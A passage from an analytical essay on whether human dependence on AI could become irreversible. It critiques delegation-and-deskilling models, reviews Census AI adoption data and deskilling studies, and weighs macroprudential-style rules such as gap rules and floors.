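In practice, the credit gap mostly measures how fast credit has been rising, much as the moving average did in the example above. In Drehmann and Yetman's comparison, the simple change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over five years predicted crises almost as well as the gap did, with no statistically significant difference. Lof and Jylha explain this mathematically by showing that when a series wanders but its changes are stable, the one-sided gap is nearly equivalent to a simple change. The gap therefore suits credit, where the dangerous periods are often those of fast growth, but not a risk that depends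 on how far a process has gone.

European authorities have moved away from the credit gap. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that these authorities do not follow the Basel guide when they set the CCyB. In a survey for the ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), most countries favoured giving the gap less prominence in EU law. By then, 17 countries in the European Economic Area had chosen to set a positive buffer in ordinary times, without waiting for the gap to open.

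### Sudden accelerations

A gap rule would still be useful for detecting faster adoption. Suppose delegation has been rising by 4 points a year and then jumps from 30% to 42% in one year. The earlier trend would have put it at 34%, so the gap is 8 points, and the rule tightens to three-quarters of its maximum. A cap at 60% would not react to the jump because delegation is still below it.

The speed of adoption can matter even when the level of dependence is modest. A hospital that moves a task to AI over ten years has time to find out which skills it still needs and to keep some staff in practice. If it does so in one year, it may dismiss people or drop its manual procedures before anyone has tested what happens when the system fails. A large gap could prompt an inspection, a rehearsal without the AI, or a temporary pause on further delegation. The regulator would first have to check that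 the jump was real, since a change in how a survey defines AI use could also widen the gap.

But this signal would disappear if delegation kept growing by 12 points a year. A regulator who extended the latest growth forward would expect 54% the next year, find 54%, and calculate a gap of zero. The gap would take longer to close if the regulator used a slower-moving trend. The regulator would have to respond when the gap first opened, and could not treat its closing as evidence that the danger had passed.

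## Why dependence on AI could be hard to reverse

A countercyclical rule fails if dependence on AI keeps rising, but dependence might also fall. Firms drop technologies that disappoint them, and people relearn skills when they need them. Dependence can move in only one direction only if one force keeps increasing delegation and another prevents it from decreasing.

### Why organisations keep delegating

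Competition is the most obvious pressure on firms to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI is easier to scale than human expertise, because an expert takes years to train, while a company can copy a capable AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Regulation also favours AI, because employers pay social security contributions and have to follow rules on wages and safety, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. A firm might therefore replace a worker even if the AI does the job no better.

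Governments have their own reason to rely on AI, since AI systems under their control don't take bribes, build rival power bases or refuse orders on principle. Individuals also come under pressure to use AI once much of public discussion and entertainment passes through it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the legal system, which most people can't use without a lawyer.

Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a conference on banking supervision, that managers' intentions to limit AI usually don't last, even when they are sincere. People come to trust AI on simple tasks that suit it, so they give it harder ones, and it becomes essential whatever senior managers want. As long as AI offers large savings, he finds it "usually not credible" when a firm says it will never use AI for some purpose or will always keep a human in the loop.

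This is a plausible judgement about incentives, but Danielsson gives no data on broken promises to support it. Suppose a bank promises that a person will review every loan decision, and the reviewers overturn one decision in 500. The next time the bank needs to cut costs, the reviewers will look expensive for how few decisions they change.

Competition and cost push firms to delegate more work to AI, but they can also push firms back to human workers. This would happen if the price of AI tripled or its mistakes became expensive. These pressures make dependence on AI one-way only if the workers are no longer available.

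### How the way back can close

Skills fade without practice, and a firm may not notice while its experienced staff remain. Danielsson points out that automation can remove junior jobs in risk management and operations, which weakens a bank's capacity for oversight over time. The bank loses little in the first year because its senior staff learned the work before AI arrived, but when they retire, nobody will have spent ten years learning to replace them.

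People may also stop learning a skill before AI can do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose that training for a profession costs £60,000 and raises a person's pay by £10,000 a year, or £300,000 over a 30-year career. If a student expects AI to take over the work five years after she qualifies, she would get back only £50,000, so she chooses something else. Employers and universities can reason the same way and close their training programmes. The profession then runs short of people, and its clients become more dependent on AI.

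This can happen even if the forecast is wrong. But a shortage raises the pay of the trained workers who remain. If the extra pay rose to £20,000 a year, the same student would gain £100,000 over five years, and the training would be worthwhile again. Anticipatory disinvestment therefore becomes hard to reverse only if pay rises too little, or too late for anyone to complete the training.

Switching the AI off also gets harder. A stock exchange can suspend trading in a panic, but Danielsson warns that authorities can't simply turn off AI systems that other systems rely on to function, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than the original fault.

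### When one institution rescues another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have over each other can do harm as easily as good. The state may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain the state, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

In their view, regulating culture could move the problem elsewhere, just as redistributing AI profits would make citizens depend on the state. If AI-made content spreads harmful ideas, the state could decide what people may publish, but it would then have more power over how citizens understand the world, including the state itself. Giving voters more control over the state would reduce that danger, but any effect the AI-made content had on voters' beliefs would then influence the state too.

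This shows that remedies have side effects, but not that they outweigh the benefits. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on state transfers and still have considerable political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need the workers who pay for the pensions, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone lives on transfers. Both points are true, but the lack of such a democracy also means that their argument has not yet been tested directly.

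### A model with two outcomes

Two groups of researchers have modeled the loss of practice mathematically. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks and learns from feedback. The person's skill, θ, ranges from 0, the level it drifts to when unused, to 1, the best possible performance. Delegation is represented by p, and the AI's skill, θ<sub>a</sub>, is fixed. The error on a task is the squared distance from perfect skill, so a person with a skill of 0.6 has an error of 0.4², or 0.16.

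Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\theta\right]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

In the skill equation, the first term in the square brackets is learning, which grows with the share of tasks the person still does and with the mistakes left to learn from. The second term is the decay of skill through delegation, and Δ sets its strength. In the delegation equation, the person delegates more when the AI's error is smaller than their own, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

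If delegation never changed, the outcome would be undramatic. Skill would settle at a single level,

$$\theta=\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

wherever it started. With Δ = 2, a worker who always delegates 30% of tasks ends with a skill of 0.54, and one who always delegates 36% ends with 0.47.

When delegation responds to performance, two stable outcomes appear. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person delegates everything and has no skill beyond the default. Between them is a saddle, a point where skill and delegation would both stay constant, but which most small disturbances turn into a lasting move away. It lies at

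$$\theta=\theta_a,\qquad p=\frac{1-\theta_a}{1-(1-\Delta)\theta_a}$$

At the saddle point, the person is as good as the AI and so has no reason to delegate more or less, and learning exactly offsets decay. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, delegation at the saddle is 33%.

Suppose the two workers above both start with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, and can adjust how much they delegate. The one who starts by delegating 30% gains skill, finds that she does better than the AI, delegates less and improves further. The one who starts by delegating 36% loses a little skill, finds that the AI does better, delegates more and loses the rest. The difference of 6 percentage points, which mattered little when delegation was fixed, now leads one worker to full skill and the other to none.

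The saddle lies on a boundary that separates starting positions that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. The boundary is lower for less skilled people, so a beginner can delegate less than an expert before heading for low skill. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that better AI never raises the boundary at any level of skill. If the AI's skill increases from 0.5 to 0.8, delegation at the saddle falls from 33% to 11%. For someone with a skill of 0.5, the boundary is then no higher than 11%, so both workers would be heading for the low-skill outcome.

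In one variant the AI keeps improving, and its skill approaches 1. The paper notes that people who would have kept their skills may then cross the moving boundary. Its equations also imply, though the paper doesn't say so, that everyone who delegates at all eventually ends in the low-skill outcome. A person's progress slows as fewer mistakes remain to learn from, while the AI keeps closing a steady share of its remaining gap to 1. The AI therefore moves ahead permanently, and delegation grows again. This could take extremely long for someone who delegates very little.

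### Short-run gains that hide a loss

A person who is less skilled than the AI does better work at first by delegating to it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that if the AI's skill stays below 1, someone who practises without AI eventually overtakes both the AI and the person who relied on it.

The values used in the paper's plots show how this happens. The learner's skill is 0.4, the AI's is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. Delegating 30% of tasks immediately cuts the learner's average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. When the equations are solved step by step, the learner's own skill rises for a while, to about 0.43, because most tasks are still practice. But the AI still does better, so delegation keeps rising, and eventually the learner's skill starts to fall. An identical learner without AI catches up in performance after only about a quarter of a time unit.

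A learner who uses AI never sees how their skills would have developed without it. On any given day, the AI does better work than the learner, so delegating more improves that day's results. By the time the loss of skill is large, going back to unaided work would make results worse at first.

Better AI makes this harder to notice. For several levels of AI skill, the table gives the saddle's delegation and the time a learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI needs to reach the AI's level. The advantage from delegating can't last longer than that time. Both columns come from the model's equations, with Δ = 2 for the first.

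| AI skill | Delegation at the saddle (%) | Time for an unaided learner to reach the AI's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10.9 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 21.7 |

So as AI improves, the amount people can safely delegate to it falls, and they may go much longer without any evidence that they delegated too much.

The long-run loss of performance depends on the optimistic assumption that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfection. If human skill instead has a ceiling of 0.9 and the AI's skill is 0.95, the unaided learner never overtakes the AI, and delegating everything gives permanently better results. The person still loses the ability to work alone, which matters if the AI fails or someone has to check it, but comparing everyday results would not show a loss.

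The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that people delegate less as soon as they do better than the AI, whereas Danielsson expects firms to keep using AI as long as it is cheaper. The model can include this if the delegation equation counts savings as well as errors. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has an error of 0.04. If the savings from using it are worth more than 0.04 on the same scale, even a perfect worker would delegate more each year, and the high-skill outcome would no longer be stable.

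Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as stylised and have not fitted it to data on real people. They chose some of its formulas to keep the mathematics manageable. They still find the same two outcomes when they add random noise, use a different measure of error or split skill into two parts, though much of this evidence comes from simulations. When they also let people learn by studying the AI's output, the low-skill outcome remains, but at a higher level of skill. With Δ = 2, an AI skill of 0.8 and learning from the AI half as strong as decay, someone who delegates everything keeps a skill of about 0.27.

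Researchers could test the central prediction by following people over many tasks and checking whether those on opposite sides of the estimated boundary diverge in skill. They would have to assign some unaided tasks at random, because people who choose which tasks to do without AI may choose the easy ones and appear more skilled than they are.

### A claimed threshold

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, also uses two equations to derive the threshold past which AI would make human capability collapse. H stands for human capability, D for delegation and K for the capability of AI:

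$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\gamma(K-H)(1-D)D+\delta D(1-D)\bar D$$

People learn at a rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at a rate β as they delegate. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning again. Delegation rises when AI is more capable than people, and γ is the strength of this effect. It also rises through social pressure as everyone else's average delegation, D̄, goes up, with δ as the strength of that pressure.

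As in the other model, full skill without delegation and full delegation without skill are both stable when K is below 1. Social pressure makes the skilled outcome more fragile. If everyone delegates equally, delegation falls only when H is greater than K + (δ/γ)D. The simulations set both γ and δ to 0.5. With K at 0.85, even a fully skilled population would keep delegating more once it delegated over 15% of its tasks.

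The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures. Average capability stays above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95. The fall is steepest near 0.85, which Park, Kim and Han call the critical threshold. Under other settings, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to about 0.92.

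In the equations without random variation, the skilled outcome remains stable until K reaches 1. The paper attributes the lower threshold of 0.85 to chance events that push people past the point of no return. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so they are already less capable than the AI when K is 0.85. In a separate analysis where people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks, they keep nearly all of their capability at every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends on how skilled people are and how much they already delegate, so it can't serve as a general limit on how capable AI should be.

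The paper estimates K for real systems by averaging the ratio of AI scores to expert human scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57 and GPT-4 gets 0.86, which puts AI past the threshold in March 2023. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, gets 0.96. If this mapping were right, the collapse should have been under way for years, though the model gives no date by which it should be visible because its steps don't represent a fixed length of time. The paper acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real jobs. One lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would also reduce its average to 0.83, just below the threshold.

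### What the data can support

The paper calibrates its forgetting rate to studies of skill loss in school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. For colonoscopy, the detection of precancerous growths fell by 21% over 12 weeks, which gives

$$\beta=-\frac{\ln(1-0.21)}{12}\approx0.02\text{ per week}$$

The rates for the other three are 0.047 per session in mathematics, 0.01 per month in navigation and 0.002 per month in flying.

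Each calibration uses one observed decline to set one parameter, so the curve has to pass through the data. A model in which skill decays at a constant rate would fit equally well, and the calibration formula is in fact that simpler model, with no learning, no decision to delegate and no threshold. Some of the declines are also rough conversions. For instance, the paper treats the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability among pilots in general.

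A larger test uses mathematics scores for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school performance. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. It also has the best (lowest) Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Its BIC is 521, compared with 541 and 547 for two simpler alternatives that use many more parameters.

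This test has little to do with AI, because it measures delegation by the share of people who use the internet. A pupil who goes online may be studying mathematics, avoiding it or doing something unrelated. Nearly all of the scores also predate the widespread use of AI chatbots. And because the test takes internet use as given, it uses only the skill equation and can't show whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, which is the feedback that creates the two outcomes.

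The comparison with other models may be unfair too. Three shared parameters can't reproduce the countries' very different scores in 2003, so the model presumably takes each country's first score as its starting point. The main alternatives count their country baselines as parameters. Counting the 15 starting points the same way would add about 69 to the model's BIC and move it from first place to last.

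### What would keep people dependent

*The enrichment paradox* claims that a society that delegated to AI for a decade might need centuries of practice without it to recover. It argues that learning requires existing skill, so people who have lost almost all of theirs can barely begin. Its supplement estimates that going from no capability to 0.5 would take about 2,000 time units (100/α, with α = 0.05) with the AI completely removed.

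The skill equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation at zero, the time to recover is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{0.5}\frac{dH}{(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)}\approx\frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

which is about 92 time units. This calculation isn't in the paper. The estimate of 2,000 seems to assume that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the very beginning, but in the equation learning speeds up as capability returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, and the equation reproduces that number if recovery starts from a capability of 0.01.

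Recovery in this model is faster than the loss. With the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 130 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and about 78 to climb back once the AI is gone. At the much slower rates fitted to the PISA scores, recovery from zero would take about 350 units, which is centuries if a unit is a year, but the loss would take even longer. Reducing ε a hundredfold, which makes people far less able to relearn, would only double the recovery time.

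Huang and Vishnoi's equations give a similar result. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates everything takes about 5.1 time units to fall from a skill of 0.5 to 0.1. Without AI, the same person takes about 3.1 time units to return to 0.5.

In both models, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating. Someone who delegates every task gets no practice, so being able to learn quickly doesn't help. Someone with little skill has good reason to keep delegating, because the AI does the work better. Taking the AI away briefly doesn't change this, because if it returns while people are still less capable than it is, they start delegating more again.

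Neither model includes the closure of training programmes or the retirement of the last people who could teach a skill. In both, a person who wants to practise can find suitable work and useful feedback. If anticipatory disinvestment has removed that work and feedback, recovery could take much longer than the equations imply, even if every AI system were switched off.

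## What has been observed of AI dependence and its reversals

It takes data rather than models to tell whether people are becoming dependent on AI and whether they recover when they stop using it. There is good evidence on how many firms use AI, much less on how it affects people's skills, and very little on recovery.

### How much work firms give to AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Until then the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau widened it to any business function, including simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The later figures below come from *Healthcare's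 AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the survey kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Survey period | What the question covered | Firms answering yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7 |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10 |
| 3–16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3 |
| 6–19 April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8 |
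| 21 September–4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6 |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0 |

The odd wording in the last row follows an order by President Trump that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which explains that the term used to be AI. In the first survey with this wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers.

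Use therefore rose by about 7 points in under 11 months while the question stayed the same. Changing the question in 2025 raised measured use by about as much in a few weeks. If a regulator had tied a gap rule to this series and used the CCyB's thresholds, the new wording alone would have raised the requirement to more than 60% of its maximum.

Firms have also adopted AI roughly as they planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched the plan. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and between 20.6% and 21.7% did in June.

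Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme use it, up from 56% in 2024. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than most, so the Census figure is a better guide to American firms in general.

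These percentages don't measure how much work has moved to AI. A company where one employee uses a chatbot to edit adverts counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

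The Census Bureau came closer to measuring delegation with extra questions it asked between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help people with tasks they already did. At most 34% had therefore replaced any tasks with AI, and 71% of the firms that had done so had replaced only a small number. This means at most about 10% of AI-using firms had replaced more than a small number of tasks. Since 18% of firms used AI at the time, that is less than 2% of American businesses.

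Large firms use AI more, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. The working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of workers at 32%. The survey relies on managers' own judgement of what counts as a small number of tasks, and only about one business in ten responded.

Most of these firms have kept their staff. Tabarrok reports that in the same Census questions, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier the figure was 94.6%. This is weak evidence against dependence, because a firm that still employs its accountants can give the work back to them if the AI fails. But the accountants may be out of practice, and total employment can stay the same while a firm stops hiring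 juniors and recruits other people instead.

The figures so far show that use of AI is rising, though much of it is shallow. A survey could measure dependence more closely by asking firms how long they could keep operating without AI and when they last tried to.

### What happens to people's skills

The most discussed evidence from real workplaces comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. *Augmentation or erosion?*,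 a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

The fall is large and matters to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and according to the review, the mix of patients or the season could have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections from the medical literature. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that AI of this type didn't help doctors detect more, so it isn't clear what they would have come to rely on.

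Randomised experiments can test cause and effect, though most have studied students or online volunteers over short periods. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. After four 90-minute sessions, those with unrestricted access scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised alone, according to *The enrichment paradox*. Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers. *The enrichment paradox* states that this removed the loss entirely, whereas *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the harm as largely mitigated. On either account, how students used the AI mattered more than whether they had it.

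The students in this trial were learning, so scoring lower than the control group may mean that they gained less skill, rather than lost skill they already had. The same applies to Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that programmers with AI access learned an unfamiliar software library less well. A profession can become dependent on AI either way, but beginners who never acquired a skill can't refresh it when the AI goes away and have to learn it from the start.

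Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions, which most of them already knew. In the better controlled of two fraction experiments, 585 people first solved a few easy problems alone. About half then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the solutions, while the others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three final problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the control group 77%, a difference of roughly one correct answer for every six people.

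An earlier experiment had found a much larger difference, 57% against 74%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have exaggerated the difference. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had copied answers from the AI.

Most of the harm in the second experiment occurred among the 61% who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Both groups had done about equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort.

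Some experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the questions were about that same problem, so the result may reflect what people had learned about it from the AI rather than a skill they could apply to other problems.

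*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) let people solving logic puzzles decide whether to ask AI for help. Those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Again, weaker players may have been more likely to ask. People's results while using AI also overestimated how well they did afterwards without it, whereas the results of those who never asked slightly underestimated their later performance. This second finding is more useful to a regulator, because it implies that an employer who looks only at everyday output would tend to overrate the staff who rely on AI most.

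Aviation has a much longer history of automation. Casner, Schooler and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulators about a decade before the current AI systems. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the pilots still handled the aircraft well by hand, but they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. *The enrichment paradox* reports failure rates of 38–44% on basic tests of situational awareness among pilots who flew manually for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight.

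Decades of automation left some of the pilots' abilities nearly intact but eroded the ones they need when the automation fails. A requirement to practise without AI would have to cover the skills people need when the AI fails, since a pilot could land by hand every week and still be slow to notice that an instrument was wrong.

### What happens when the AI goes away

All of these experiments measure people soon after they use AI, and a score that is low five minutes later may be back to normal the next day. Liu and colleagues cite Barcaui (2025), who found persistently lower performance among undergraduates after coursework with AI, which suggests that the effect doesn't always fade at once. To test decisively for a ratchet, researchers would need to keep testing the same people after they lose access to AI, to see how much of their lost skill they regain and how fast.

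The closest observation of AI dependence and its reversal comes from a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three clinics through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with finding adenomas.

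| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the clinics stopped using it, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its level before AI, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients and procedures.

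This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes an odds ratio as low as 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

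The trial also could not measure recovery, because it found no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors averaged about 174 procedures each in the last phase. If they were rusty for the first 20 and then back to normal, the average would barely change. Results for each successive batch of procedures after the AI was removed could reveal such a dip, though six doctors are too few to measure it precisely. The Polish study did find a decline, but it could not measure recovery because it ended while the centres were still using AI.

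*The enrichment paradox* presents Bastani's experiment as early evidence about recovery. It claims that students who kept up some practice "recovered fully", while those who delegated completely had persistent deficits. But the students with the tutoring version were a separate group who never had a deficit to recover from. Their scores show that a different design can prevent harm, but not whether the students with unrestricted access caught up later.

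Short-run harm from copying answers is fairly well established. Lasting loss among experienced professionals is still disputed, and irreversible loss is still a prediction.

### Retreat and backlash

A fall in AI use would be the simplest sign that firms were becoming less dependent on it. There seemed to be one in 2025, when a chart by the investment firm Apollo showed use at companies with at least 250 employees slipping from about 14% in July to 12% by late summer. Willison's update of the chart a year later used a broader question, and showed use at large companies rising from around 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. Because the question changed, it is impossible to tell whether the 2025 dip was real, but if it was, it didn't last.

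The share of firms using AI can rise even when many firms stop using it. If 8% of firms start using AI in a year and 3% stop, the survey shows a rise of 5 points. Because each business in the Census sample answers every 12 weeks for a year, the Bureau could count how many stop and how many of those later start again.

A firm that gives up AI can rehire easily only while other firms still employ and train people who do the work. Early cases of rehiring would therefore be weak evidence of how reversible dependence will be once a whole industry has automated.

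Jedlička, who criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out feedback that would slow the danger, thinks the larger reversals will be political. He argues that people act on how they interpret a technology, whatever its measurable effects. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over their work or their institutions, they may organise against it long before it could do so, which would make the takeover less likely. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people anticipating a technological threshold.

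He gives some reasons to expect more than complaints. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s had few resources, and their direct impact was often short-lived. But many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. People also tend to resist when they feel they are losing a freedom to someone else's control, which psychologists call reactance.

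Countries may also diverge. Jedlička contrasts the EU's stricter law and stronger worker protection with the largely voluntary approach in the United States and the Chinese state's control over both companies and public debate. If these differences persist, a single worldwide path to disempowerment looks less likely. A country that kept people in a profession could also train people elsewhere to restart it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that holds back on AI will lose out to its competitors. This is true if AI makes the work much cheaper, but less so if the restriction covers only a small part of the economy.

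Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes weaken his own argument because they reinforce dependence. He expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a political bloc that defends further dependence. He also describes technological lock-in, in which sunk costs and established routines make an early choice hard to undo, and he thinks people may become attached to AI companions. He admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios "for an extended period" before unrest interrupts them.

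The best reply to him is that resistance may weaken as people lose leverage. A strike hurts an employer because the employer needs the strikers. Writers could stop productions in 2023 because studios had no other way to get usable scripts, but the same strike would accomplish little if AI could write them. Kulveit and colleagues see similar leverage in the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders, which would also disappear if AI could do their jobs. Backlash would then be strongest early on, while the harm is hard to see, and would be at its weakest by the time most people agree that there is a problem.

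How fast people lose leverage depends on which tasks they keep. A few hundred people can stop a port if nobody else can operate the cranes, so workers who do only 10% of the tasks may keep great power if the other 90% can't proceed without them. Voters also keep some leverage as long as governments respect elections. The Census figures suggest that in 2026 most American firms still needed people for nearly everything they did. The reply to Jedlička is therefore a forecast about a later stage, and his objection is stronger at present.

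Even if Jedlička is right, countercyclical rules might not work, because the branching paths he describes are unpredictable rather than cyclical. A strike wave or a ban could reduce one country's dependence on AI for a decade, or a failed revolt could make it grow faster. None of these would return delegation to a known normal level, as a credit bust is supposed to do for lending.

### An investment bust on a rising trend

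Dependence on AI could rise over decades while investment in it goes through booms and busts. The dot-com crash is a partial precedent, because share prices and investment collapsed while people kept moving online. A bust could make AI cheaper for a while if bankrupt owners sold their data centres to companies that kept them running.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large a bust would have to be to reduce delegation. Suppose AI's share of a profession's tasks starts at 10% and rises by 4 points a year on average, with a ten-year cycle on top. After $t$ years the share is

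$$D(t)=10+4t+A\sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

where $A$ is the size of the swing above and below the trend. At its steepest, the cycle pulls the share down by $2\pi A/10$ points a year. Delegation falls only if this exceeds the 4 points that the trend adds, so $A$ has to be greater than about 6.4 points.

With a swing of 8 points, AI's share of the work is furthest above its trend after 2.5 years, at 28%, and furthest below it after 7.5 years, at 32%. A rule based on the gap from the trend would release its whole requirement between those two dates, although AI does more of the work at the later one. The share does fall between them, from 30.7% to 29.3% over about two years. Its next low point, ten years after the 29.3% low, is 69%.

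A bigger bust would give people a real chance to rebuild their skills. With a swing of 15 points, delegation would drop from about 36% to 24% over three and a half years, so workers would take back roughly an eighth of all tasks. Whether they would do them well depends on skill recovery, which nobody has yet measured. Delegation would still be about 64% at the bottom of the following bust.

For banks that have lent heavily to AI companies, such a bust would be an ordinary credit loss, and the CCyB would be a suitable tool. Users of AI would instead need people who can do the work at short notice if their supplier fails or triples its prices, and a bust would show whether they still have them. Researchers could also learn a lot from how firms respond. Firms that went back to human work within weeks would have been using AI without depending on it, and firms that paid almost any price to keep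 it probably had no alternative.

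## Minimum requirements that stay in force in good times and bad

A firm can go back to human work during an AI outage only if it still has people who can do it. A regulator could make firms keep such people by setting a floor, a minimum that stays in force in good times and bad. A floor avoids the errors of a gap rule because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a trend or notice a boom.

Bank regulation has two minimum requirements that stay in force in good times and bad, the leverage ratio and the output floor. Authorities also keep the positive neutral CCyB above zero in normal times, but they can release it, and it guards against a different danger.

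### The positive neutral buffer

Positive neutral rates became more popular after 2020, when many authorities had little buffer to release. At the end of 2019, the CCyB in the EU was only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, out of total buffers of 4.0%, according to the ECB/ESRB.

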